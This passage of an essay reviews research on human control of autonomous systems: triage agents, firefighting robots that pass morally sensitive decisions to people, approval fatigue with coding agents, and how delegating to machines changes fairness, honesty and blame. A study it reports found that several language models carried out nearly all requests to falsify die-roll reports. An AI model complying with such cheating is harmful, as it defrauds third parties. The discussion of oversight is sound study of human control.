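Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked laypeople which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as waiting time, number of child dependents and expected years of life gained. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, the average rate at which people changed their answer to a repeated comparison ranged from 6% to 20%. People were less consistent on comparisons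 with more trade-offs, which are also where a physician would most want guidance.

The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted a lot than for the most stable people. Predictions for the unstable group generally became less accurate as time passed after training. A smaller study of the same problem, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), had already found that models trained on different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions.

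People's choices can also differ from their statements about how they choose. In one of three comparisons that Keswani and colleagues made, the gap between the features people said they used and the features that best explained their choices was largest among those who answered most consistently. These people relied on only a few features but named more. A rule built from their statements would give weight to features that hardly affect their decisions. But the choices may be mistaken rather than the statements, since someone may sincerely believe that a patient's dependents should count and forget about them by the fortieth choice.

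Changing one's mind isn't always a failure. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four people changed their view of whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it, two of them when the interviewer asked why dependents should count. This supports asking people early and more than once, which planners have time to do. They could collect choices on one day, show people their inconsistent answers on another, and then discuss the hard cases before anyone sets the rule. The triage participants responded to a short list of statements only once, between two rounds of a game, and their agents followed those answers from then on.

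More recent systems use language models instead of scoring rules. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of medical triage scenarios in which each possible answer reflects a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. The model is given a target level and must pick the matching answer. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses six such attributes, including fairness and adherence to protocol. Unlike a formula with five factors, a language model can take a full description of the patient into account. But the 2024 scenarios test one attribute at a time, whereas a physician has to know what to do when fairness and caution favor different patients. People who instruct such a model would still have to decide how it should handle those conflicts, just as the triage researchers had to choose their weights.

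### Seven health professionals

In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues tested an earlier version of the simulation with seven health professionals. They call them ambulance nurses in the introduction to their 2021 paper, but their description of the sample lists four volunteers who had done triage, for example with the Red Cross, and three people who worked in a hospital. The participants went through the same four arrangements in a fixed order, thinking aloud as they worked, and were then interviewed. On average, they rated the realism of the task at 76 out of 100.

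Six of the seven participants liked the pre-instructed agent least. The seventh preferred it, but only if a human could overrule it. All seven were uncomfortable that they could not overrule it, and one said, "I do not feel part of a team". None felt they were exercising control when they answered the questionnaire, although some noticed that the agent was following their answers.

Van der Waa and colleagues attribute this to the delay between an instruction and its effect. When the professionals divided the patients with the agent, they could take a patient back and see the effect at once. Their answers to the questionnaire affected patients who had not yet arrived, and the agent then made its decisions faster than anyone could follow. One professional who tried to read an explanation complained of missing three other patients while doing so.

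The scoring rule suggests a simpler reason. In this version, each social factor moved a patient's score by only 0.25, and the cut-offs lay 0.5 away from the scores for mild, moderate and severe symptoms. If a professional had a firm view on one factor and none on the other three, the agent would never have acted on that view, and the professional would have been right to feel no control. Two factors in a patient's favor were enough to move the patient up a level, but it took at least three against to move the patient down. This asymmetry seems unintended and results from how the formula treats a score exactly on a cut-off.

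In the full pattern, people repeat the elicitation after every task and correct the agent's values. This part of the pattern might have helped most, but neither study tried it. Participants gave their answers once and never saw a correction take effect. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that an agent could simulate the consequences of its instructions beforehand, so that people see what their answers would do. That would shorten the wait for feedback to a few moments, and it would also have shown which answers changed nothing.

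The professionals felt least responsible for the patients handled by the pre-instructed agent. Working with AI doesn't always reduce people's sense of responsibility. In an experiment reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility for a moral failure higher than people with a human teammate did (47.8 versus 40.8 on average). The professionals may have felt detached more because they took no part in the work than because a machine did it.

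Van den Bosch and colleagues infer from both triage studies that prior control contributes little to meaningful human control. This goes too far, because the studies tested a weak form of prior control that a commander would not expect to work well with a soldier either. Participants answered a few multiple-choice questions, could not revise their answers, and had not seen a test of the formula that used them.

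Advice, which five of the seven professionals ranked first, may also give people less control than they think. The agent's advice came from ten people without medical expertise, who had assigned care to the same patients with no limit on beds. Many of the professionals assumed that it reflected what doctors generally do, and when it differed from their own opinion, they took this as a sign to change their decision. One remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

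Two further studies suggest that this was not limited to seven people under time pressure. Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, gave some participants sound advice and others biased advice in a similar simulation. Their exploratory data suggest that people may not have enough control to correct the bias. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients before and after seeing a computed estimate. The advice shifted the physicians' estimates by about 30% on average, according to LISAvienna, a life-science platform in Vienna. Some of that shift may have been justified, because physicians should revise their estimates when they see a good one.

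A biased instruction given beforehand can do as much harm as biased advice, and it affects every patient without anyone having to approve each decision. But the people responsible can examine it before the first patient arrives by running it on invented patients who differ only in gender or profession. It is much harder to test the judgment of a tired physician who has just read a recommendation on a screen in this way.

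## Firefighting robots that pass the sensitive decisions to people

The most successful teams in the triage experiment had an agent that handed patients with close scores to a person. A machine can also hand over decisions according to how morally sensitive they are. It scores each decision as it comes up, gives it to a person if the score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise makes the decision itself. This is the main alternative to dividing a mission in advance, because people decide when they can see the actual situation. It also differs from the takeover pattern, in which the person has to notice that a moral decision is coming.

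In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested this arrangement with simulated firefighting robots. They modelled the task on how the Rotterdam fire brigade works with its robot.

### How the robot scores a decision

The simulated robot searches a burning office building for victims, and four kinds of decision come up:

- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to containing the fire
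- whether to put out a fire first or evacuate the mildly injured people next to it
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim

Experienced firefighters first named the features they considered most important for each decision, such as the temperature or the number of victims. The researchers then described two versions of each situation to 54 people, who rated the moral sensitivity of each version from 0 to 6. They also said what would have to change for them to give a different rating, and how comfortable they would be with a robot making the decision. This produced 1,153 data points. Eight direct ratings from each person would make only 432, so most of the data probably came from asking what would change the ratings.

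From these data the researchers fitted four linear regressions, one for each kind of decision. A linear regression finds the weights with which a set of features best predicts a rating. For the decision to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim, the result was

M = 6.47 − 0.050·R − 1.91·T − 0.48·D

where M is the predicted moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes the building can burn before it collapses. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise.

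According to another regression, which used the comfort ratings, people began to feel uncomfortable about a robot making a decision when the decision's sensitivity reached 4.2. The researchers built two robots with thresholds on either side of that value. The less autonomous one passed every decision that scored above 3.5 to a person, and the more autonomous one passed on only those above 5.0.

Suppose a robot finds a critically injured woman far from the source of the fire. The temperature is above the safety threshold and the building will stand for another 40 minutes. The score is 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47, so the less autonomous robot asks a person whether to send in firefighters, while the more autonomous robot decides for itself. Other conditions give other results:

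| Minutes to collapse | Temperature | Score | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Below threshold | 2.56 | Decides | Decides |
| 40 | Above threshold | 4.47 | Asks a person | Decides |
| 25 | Above threshold | 5.22 | Asks a person | Asks a person |

If the temperature is below the safety threshold, the formula's score can never exceed 4.56, so the more autonomous robot would decide by itself whether to send people into a building that was about to collapse. In hot conditions it would ask a person only when less than about 29 minutes remained, so people would get the decision when they had the least time to make it.

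It is also unclear what the raters were rating. In the formula for the rescue decision, a victim close to the fire makes the decision slightly less sensitive. In the formula for finding the source of the fire, one known victim adds more to the score than several do, and the score is highest when the temperature is close to the safety threshold, not above it. These weights make little sense if the raters considered only how much was at stake. They may also have counted how hard the decision was, since it's fairly obvious that firefighters shouldn't enter a building that is far too hot. This matters for dividing the work because planners can settle a grave decision in advance if the answer is obvious, and people are needed most for decisions where it isn't.

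### Seventy-two people and two robots

In the experiment, 72 people each did two search-and-rescue tasks of up to 15 minutes on a laptop, one with each robot. They could always override the robot's choice of who should decide, whether it had chosen itself or them. The robots told everyone the situation, the options, who would decide and how sensitive the decision was. A third of the participants got only this information. Another third also saw how much each feature had contributed to the sensitivity score, and the rest also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

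| Measure | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions passed to the person | 71% | 19% | Set by the design |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 | 0.36 |
| Agreement, as participants rated it | Higher | Lower | 0.33 |
| Agreement, as the share of choices not overridden | Higher | Lower | 0.63 |
| Meaningful human control (0 to 100%) | 50.6% | 46.9% | 0.26 |

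All four differences in the lower rows were statistically significant. Neither participants' trust in the robots' competence nor the share of victims they rescued differed clearly.

The evidence is mixed for Verhagen and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer more involvement to more robot autonomy. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one passed nearly four times as many decisions to them as the other. Among those who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 the more autonomous one, and five had no preference. The overrides are better evidence, because participants could object to a particular choice without noticing a general difference.

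The difference in control is small and results partly from how control was measured. Each participant's score was the lowest of five components, one of which was whether they had intervened correctly. With the less autonomous robot, a participant who never intervened made no mistakes on this component. With the more autonomous robot, the researchers counted letting the robot keep a decision that scored between 4.2 and 5.0 as a mistake. Participants took over only 27% of those decisions. That figure is more informative than the control score because it shows that people often leave a sensitive decision to a machine even when they can see the decision's score and need only press a button to take over.

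Participants whose explanations showed the possible consequences left fewer of the robot's choices in place than the other two groups (effect size 0.34), mainly because they made more decisions themselves. The overall association between the type of explanation and what people did was weak (Cramér's V = 0.086, where 1 is a perfect association). With the more autonomous robot, the gap grew once the score passed about 4.1. Verhagen and colleagues interpret this as people taking on more moral responsibility, and several participants mentioned responsibility in interviews. This doesn't show that people made better decisions, and the explanations had no clear effect on the control score or the number of victims rescued.

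Participants' bad decisions also had mild consequences. If they sent firefighters into conditions that were too dangerous, the firefighters turned back, so no decision could get anyone killed. The researchers recruited participants from their university and personal contacts. Of the 72, 68 were under 35 and at least 67 had a university degree. A fire commander who has lost people in a building might take over from the robot more often than these participants did, or might trust a robot that follows the guidelines and take over less often.

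### What people had already decided

The person who receives a decision knows how hot the building is and who is inside, which a planner could only guess. Much of the arrangement is still prior control, though. Before the robot entered the building, people had chosen the four kinds of decision, the features, the weights and the threshold, and the researchers had written the lists of possible consequences by hand.

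As with the drone's person detector, whoever sets the threshold decides which moral questions reach a person. Verhagen and colleagues based theirs on comfort, and acknowledge that there is no absolute truth about when a robot should hand over a decision. Comfort is a reasonable starting point, but people may be comfortable with a robot because they overestimate it. An average also hides disagreement. If half the raters felt uncomfortable at a score of 3 and the other half at 5.4, the average of 4.2 would suit neither group.

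Handing over decisions also requires somebody to be available. If the connection fails or the commander is busy with another crew, the robot needs a default, as the surveillance drone does. Setting that default means deciding in advance how to handle the cases that the designers considered too sensitive for the robot.

Relieving people of other work can make them more available. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a later system for firefighting robots that proposes where to go next, explains why, and drives there by itself. Firefighters otherwise have to steer by camera, which is hard in smoke. Without having to steer, they can pay more attention to the decisions that the robot passes on.

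### Can a machine recognize a moral decision?

The simulated robots did not have to recognize that a decision was moral, because the researchers had already listed the four kinds that mattered. If a victim refused to leave without a colleague trapped on another floor, no formula would apply and the robot would not ask anyone. To handle such cases, a robot needs a general ability to recognize morally sensitive situations. That ability seemed out of reach when van der Waa and colleagues described this division of work in 2020, but it no longer does, because of language models.

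Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight language models 1,000 short moral cases and asked them to list everything morally relevant in each. They then repeated the cases with distractions, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else. A model that can pick out what matters should give much the same list both times. They compared the lists with software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A much smaller and older model often scored no higher than the unrelated lists, so the measure can detect failure.

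This result is more optimistic than those of several studies from 2025 and 2026, including one by some of the same researchers. Kilov and colleagues suspect that poor test methods explain some of the earlier pessimism. They point out that their own test has limits too. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, and a model that gave the same vague list for every distracted version would pass. The test also covers only written cases, so it can't show how a model would act.

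The test also did not measure whether a robot could decide when to ask a person. Every case was a moral one, and the researchers had filtered out those with too little moral content. A firefighting robot would have to use camera images and sensor readings to pick out a few sensitive decisions among many ordinary ones. A test of this ability would need to mix both kinds of decision and count the sensitive ones the model missed and the ordinary ones it flagged.

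In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that contemporary AI agents are "severely lacking" in their capacity for moral decisions, but they cite studies from 2020 to 2023 for this. Current models can probably recognize most morally sensitive situations described to them in words, but it is unclear how reliably they do so in a smoke-filled corridor.

Even a model that did this perfectly would raise a problem of principle. Van Diggelen and colleagues count a decision to delegate as a moral decision, so a robot that chooses whether to involve a person is arguably making one. A good reply for the regression formulas is that people chose the weights and the threshold, and the robot only does the arithmetic. The reply is weaker for a language model, because nobody has written down the weights it gives to different considerations. People can still test such a model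 before the mission and decide whether its error rates are acceptable, as they would for a person detector.

### People who are asked too often

A cautious designer might set a low threshold so that the robot asks about anything that could be sensitive. This risks *approval fatigue*, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving", as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts it. Most recent evidence of this comes from coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on someone's computer. Many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file.

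Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is how often people block dangerous commands. The website Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test people blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for automatic review at the time, so it had an interest in the comparison, but a decline of that size is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

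People who review finished code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Some reviewers may have approved more because they had learned that the agents' code was usually good. The typical size of the changes stayed the same, but size is a poor measure of quality.

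Developers partly recognize this in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. But 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. People therefore seem to save their attention for the requests they think need it, but it can be difficult to tell which those are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports. In 31, the approval requests didn't tell the user what the command would do. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

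A firefighter faces a somewhat different task. The robot in the experiment asked people to choose between two options, so they couldn't just click "approve", though they could still choose out of habit. It also made few requests, since the published statistics imply about 13 decisions per task, of which the less autonomous robot would have passed on about nine in 15 minutes. The experiment was too short to show what happens after 50 requests. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people who use an agent have to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time, and the same is true of a commander at a fire.

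The obvious remedy is to ask people less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to proceed smoothly when the stakes are low and to demand more thought from people when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

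Some invented figures show why this could help. Suppose that 10 of 100 decisions are sensitive. With a low threshold, the robot passes on 60 decisions, including all 10 sensitive ones, but the person thinks properly about only half of the 60, so five sensitive decisions get proper thought. With a higher threshold, the robot passes on 15, including eight sensitive ones, and the person thinks properly about 90% of the 15. About seven sensitive decisions then get proper thought, even though the robot makes two of the sensitive decisions without the person. The best threshold therefore depends on the people as well as the decisions, and it may need to rise during a long shift.

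### Wanting to be asked

People say they want to keep the important decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before about tasks in nine areas of life. They wanted AI to do the entire task in only 15% of their answers, and none of it in 16%. They were most reluctant about mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none", compared with 10% for travel. One respondent wanted an AI system to adjust the management of a health condition "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes", which is roughly how the firefighting robots work.

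Wheeler and colleagues report that respondents often wanted to keep oversight or final authority. But only 8.8% of the codable written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so many people may have taken their own authority for granted. The survey also measured what people say about imagined tasks, not what they do when a request appears.

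In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second left these decisions to an automated reviewer. A third group set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

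The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. This is weak evidence against deciding in advance, because these participants mostly hadn't done so. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, they approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 went through under an "allow" rule.

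The result also casts doubt on the idea that people will judge well if a machine asks them less often. The group with rules got about 11 requests each instead of 18, yet approved unwanted actions more readily. The reason is uncertain because Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways. Participants who had set rules may have assumed that anything reaching them had already been checked. If so, people might similarly trust a robot that asks them only about the decisions it has scored as sensitive.

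People may judge whole plans better than individual steps. Hyrax reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but approve nearly all of its individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably just requests for a better plan, but the rate still suggests that people read plans before accepting them. People are also ready to commit to some decisions in advance. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give one full administrative control of a computer. A person can turn such a refusal into a fixed rule before the agent starts, so that enforcing it doesn't depend on someone staying alert through dozens of requests.

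## What people choose, and who is blamed, when a machine is instructed beforehand

People may choose differently when they decide early, and differently again when a machine will act for them. Some experiments suggest they become fairer, and others that they become more willing to cheat. So someone who turns a refusal into a fixed rule may be changing their choice, though they probably assume that they would have refused in the moment too and that the rule only saves them from having to stay alert.

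### Fairer choices in advance

Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch ran five experiments with 1,225 volunteers for *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). Participants imagined riding in a car that had stopped. They could run the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to help the environment. This is a *social dilemma*, in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone loses if they all act selfishly.

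According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans each played ten rounds with three other people in the first experiment. Half chose as they went along and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed it were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off, however selfish or selfless they considered themselves. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the effect persisted when people could reprogram the car during the game and also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars.

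De Melo and his coauthors think that programming makes the selfish short-term reward less salient, so people give more weight to wider goals. They had expected programming to make people more selfish because, as Gratch explained in the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019), earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested it would.

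An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), gives a better idea of the cause. Its main test was the ultimatum game, in which one player gets 20 lottery tickets and offers some of them to another. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Participants also played a variant in which only the player who rejects the offer loses tickets. They played either directly or through a software agent that did exactly what they specified.

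Across both games, people who programmed an agent offered 7.22 tickets on average, compared with 6.39 for people who played directly. In a second experiment, participants received an unfair offer of two or three tickets. Those who played directly accepted it 62% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had programmed an agent.

A third experiment left out the agent and had people state their decisions in advance. They became fairer in much the same way, which suggests that deciding in advance matters more than using a machine. In this procedure, which economists call the *strategy method*, people say what they would do in every situation that might arise before they know which one will. De Melo and colleagues argue that comparing all the situations makes people want to be consistent, and that they rely on social norms to achieve this.

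The sizes of the effects fit that explanation. People making offers programmed only a single number, and their offers rose by less than one ticket (p = .043). The acceptance rate fell by 23 percentage points (p < .001) among people receiving offers, who had to enter a decision for every possible offer. The two roles differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, planners may make better moral decisions by working through many what-if scenarios than by writing down one number, in addition to finding situations they would otherwise overlook.

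People who decided in advance were "fairer" only in the sense that they applied a norm more strictly, which isn't the same as being kinder. Someone who rejects an offer of three tickets out of 20 gets none, and in the ultimatum game the other player gets none either. In a fourth experiment, on negotiation, people who acted through an agent were less likely to concede to a tough opponent and less likely to reach any agreement. That strictness is welcome if the norm protects civilians from intrusion, but a planner who believes in retaliation might become stricter about that too.

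Another possible benefit is that people can't abandon a plan halfway through. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), each member of a six-person group received 40 units of play money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, everyone had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. A fair share was therefore 2 units a round, or half of each person's money.

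Eight of the 12 groups that played directly reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 groups whose members chose ready-made agents and seven of the eight whose members customized their own. With so few groups, this is weak evidence that delegation helps. If delegation made no difference, an advantage at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment device. Once people have handed over their moves, they can't give in to temptation or stop contributing because others have let them down. When participants customized their agents, 41% had them make up for low contributions by the rest of the group, while only about 10% had them reciprocate. People probably find it easier to program an agent to make up for others' selfishness every round than to do it themselves.

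The triage participants disliked being unable to overrule their agent, but the same restriction may have increased cooperation in the car study. It can't fully explain the increase, because people who could reprogram their cars at any time also cooperated more.

In some negotiation studies that de Melo and colleagues review, however, people programmed their agents to be more demanding than they were themselves. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* found that Chinese participants cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle in advance. When participants could change an automatic system's decisions, they cooperated more if the system had started out more cooperative. Whoever chooses the starting settings may therefore influence the result even if users can change them.

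### Dice, examples and a dial

The evidence that instructing a machine can make people behave worse comes mainly from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). The study used a standard test of honesty in which a participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns that many cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60.

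Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it, and instructed the program in one of three ways.

| How the rolls were reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| By the participant | Reporting every roll correctly | About 95% |
| By a machine following explicit rules | Entering the true number for each of the six faces | About 75% |
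| By a machine trained on examples | Choosing the dataset in which reports matched rolls | About 50% |
| By a machine given a goal | Setting a dial to "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

The rates were nearly the same in two studies. In one, 597 people had no choice about whether to delegate. In the other, which had 801 participants, those assigned to a machine could choose, and about half of them delegated.

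Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to *plausible deniability*. People like to think of themselves as honest, which limits how much they cheat. To cheat with a rule, a participant had to enter something like "if the die shows 3, report 6", whereas cheating with the dial only required turning it toward "maximize profit". The program then set a target total between 35 and 60 and changed rolls at random until they added up to it, so the participant never chose which rolls to falsify.

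When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each dataset would do, the most common answer was correct for every dataset, so most participants could probably foresee the cheating. They seem to have benefited from not having to ask for it explicitly.

The 15% figure is close to what chance would produce. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. Random choices would have been honest 33% of the time with the three datasets and practically never with the explicit rules. Someone who stopped one notch short of full accuracy, perhaps as a compromise, counted as a partial cheat. The differences are not just a result of this scoring, because full cheating also became more common with examples and goals, and the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers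 instead. But the table is better evidence that vague instructions encourage cheating than of how many people would cheat.

In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a person and once for a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a similar share to that with explicit rules. They didn't clearly ask machines for more cheating than they asked of people. In a version of the study about taxes, in which the money went to the Red Cross, participants intended machines to declare a slightly smaller share of income (82.9%) than people (85.0%).

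The agents differed much more in how often they complied. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money. These language models are several generations old, and current ones may refuse more often.

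When a planner briefs soldiers, one of them may object to an improper order. A drone's flight software can't refuse on moral grounds, so entering the order directly into a machine removes that safeguard. This is a problem for Hepworth and colleagues' proposal to command machines the way officers command subordinates, because the military practice depends partly on subordinates who will sometimes refuse.

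### Why the findings differ

According to recent reviews, both results are real and depend on circumstances. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people bargain more fairly through programmed agents, but that delegation can also lead to selfishness and cheating. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that delegation encourages prosocial behavior only under some conditions.

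One of those conditions is probably how much the machine fills in. The agents in the 2018 bargaining games had no freedom, so participants who wanted to make an unfair offer had to specify it themselves. The die-roll participants who gave examples or goals could leave the dishonesty to the software, and they cheated the most.

This doesn't explain why people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not anticipated that result, and it conflicts with the idea that deciding in advance makes people stick to norms. A few differences between the experiments may help:

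- A lie entered as a rule covers more than one report. Four of the ten rolls were threes, so a single false entry for that number falsified four reports, whereas someone reporting in person had to lie four times.
- The die-roll task had no obvious victim. In the bargaining games, another player appeared to gain or lose, and most people know the norm about sharing with others.
- People who reported rolls themselves were already 95% honest. The task could easily reveal a harmful effect of deciding in advance, but it left almost no room for a beneficial one.

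The die-roll studies also changed two things at once, because participants who delegated decided earlier and acted through a machine. De Melo and colleagues separated the two by having people decide early without an agent. Nobody knows what would happen if die-roll participants wrote their own reporting rules and then had to carry them out in person. If they cheated as much as the people who gave rules to a machine, deciding early would be the likely cause, but if they were as honest as the people who simply reported the rolls, the likely cause would be the use of a machine.

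Neither line of research closely matches the drone planner's position. In a social dilemma, the people who program the machines all benefit if everyone cooperates. A planner who permits low flight over a village doesn't live there, and gets better pictures while only the villagers suffer the intrusion. De Melo mentions a related conflict over driverless cars, in which people want other people's cars to save as many lives as possible but their own to protect the driver. A commission that includes villagers therefore has an advantage over a planner working alone, even if the planner is conscientious and has plenty of time.

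### How precise an instruction should be

The die-roll results suggest a further problem with goal-based instructions, such as the one to photograph every roof and disturb the residents as little as possible. A planner under pressure to bring back good pictures can get low flights over occupied courtyards without ordering them, and can later blame the software's interpretation. Some planners would hesitate if they had to enter "fly at 30 m over people".

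Precision matters most where the planner would gain from a harmful interpretation of the instruction. In those cases, the instruction should state the action plainly enough that the planner has to acknowledge it. It can be less precise where the planner has no reason to cheat. For example, which side of an empty field to cross can be left to the drone.

Showing planners a simulation of what the drone would do might help, as van der Waa and colleagues suggested for triage. But this may not be enough, since people could mostly predict what the trained machines in the die-roll study would do. Planners may also have to approve the result explicitly, for example by signing off on each simulated flight below 100 m over people. Köbis and colleagues didn't test this, though it follows fairly naturally from their explanation.

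Choosing a ready-made machine can provide the same deniability as giving a machine a vague goal. In another study, participants picked an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A commander choosing between two person detectors could similarly favor the one that interrupts fewer inspections, without ever having to say that it interrupts fewer because it misses more people.

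Precise wording also worked better on the language models. Köbis and colleagues used reminders to try to stop the models from cheating. After a general statement that dishonesty violates fairness, three of the four models still cheated in most cases. The most effective message was a ban on misreporting die rolls "under any circumstances", added at the end of the user's instructions. The researchers found this discouraging, because somebody would have to write a separate ban for every task. That is a serious obstacle for a general-purpose assistant but a much smaller one for a planned mission, where the planner already has to write task-specific prohibitions.

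### Who gets the blame

Prior instructions also affect whom people blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. She named it after the part of a car that absorbs an impact to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practice, and they stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but focusing on them hides the earlier decisions that made those mistakes likely.

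Dividing the mission in advance should prevent this particular injustice, because no operator is on duty to take the blame. *Tracing*, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, would then lead to people who made decisions earlier. Whether the public would blame those people is an empirical question.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 people. Participants read about Astra, a fictional AI system for hospital triage, which misclassified a patient who then died. They rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. The nurse either had to authorize each decision (in the loop), could intervene when necessary (on the loop), or had no control once the system was running (out of the loop).

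Participants gave Astra about the same responsibility in all three versions. They also rated a nurse who authorized decisions almost the same as one who only supervised them. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed the nurse's rating greatly (Cohen's d above 1.39) and the ratings of the IT staff and the board less, but still substantially (above 0.73). Presumably the nurse was blamed less and the other two more.

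That is roughly the right direction for an arrangement in which nobody can intervene. Blaming the other two nurses equally is harder to defend. A nurse who authorizes each decision has that decision in front of her, whereas a supervising nurse first has to notice that something is wrong. If she supervises dozens of decisions an hour, she may have very little control, yet people seem to blame her as if she had approved the fatal one.

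The second experiment also varied whether the system met the conditions of tracking and tracing. This affected the ratings of the IT staff and the board but made no detectable difference to the nurse's. The effects were statistically clear but fairly small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in the IT staff's ratings and 3% in the board's. People therefore blamed those higher up for bad design but didn't excuse the nurse who had to work with it, which is close to what Elish describes.

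People also shift responsibility toward a human when they have no evidence about who made the mistake. In the second study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, 602 people read that a two-member team at a bank had made an error with loan applications, then divided responsibility between the members on a scale from 0 to 100. When both members were human, they gave the first employee a little over 50. When the other member was an AI system, they gave the same employee about 65. It made no clear difference whether the team had falsified customers' finances or merely mixed up file numbers.

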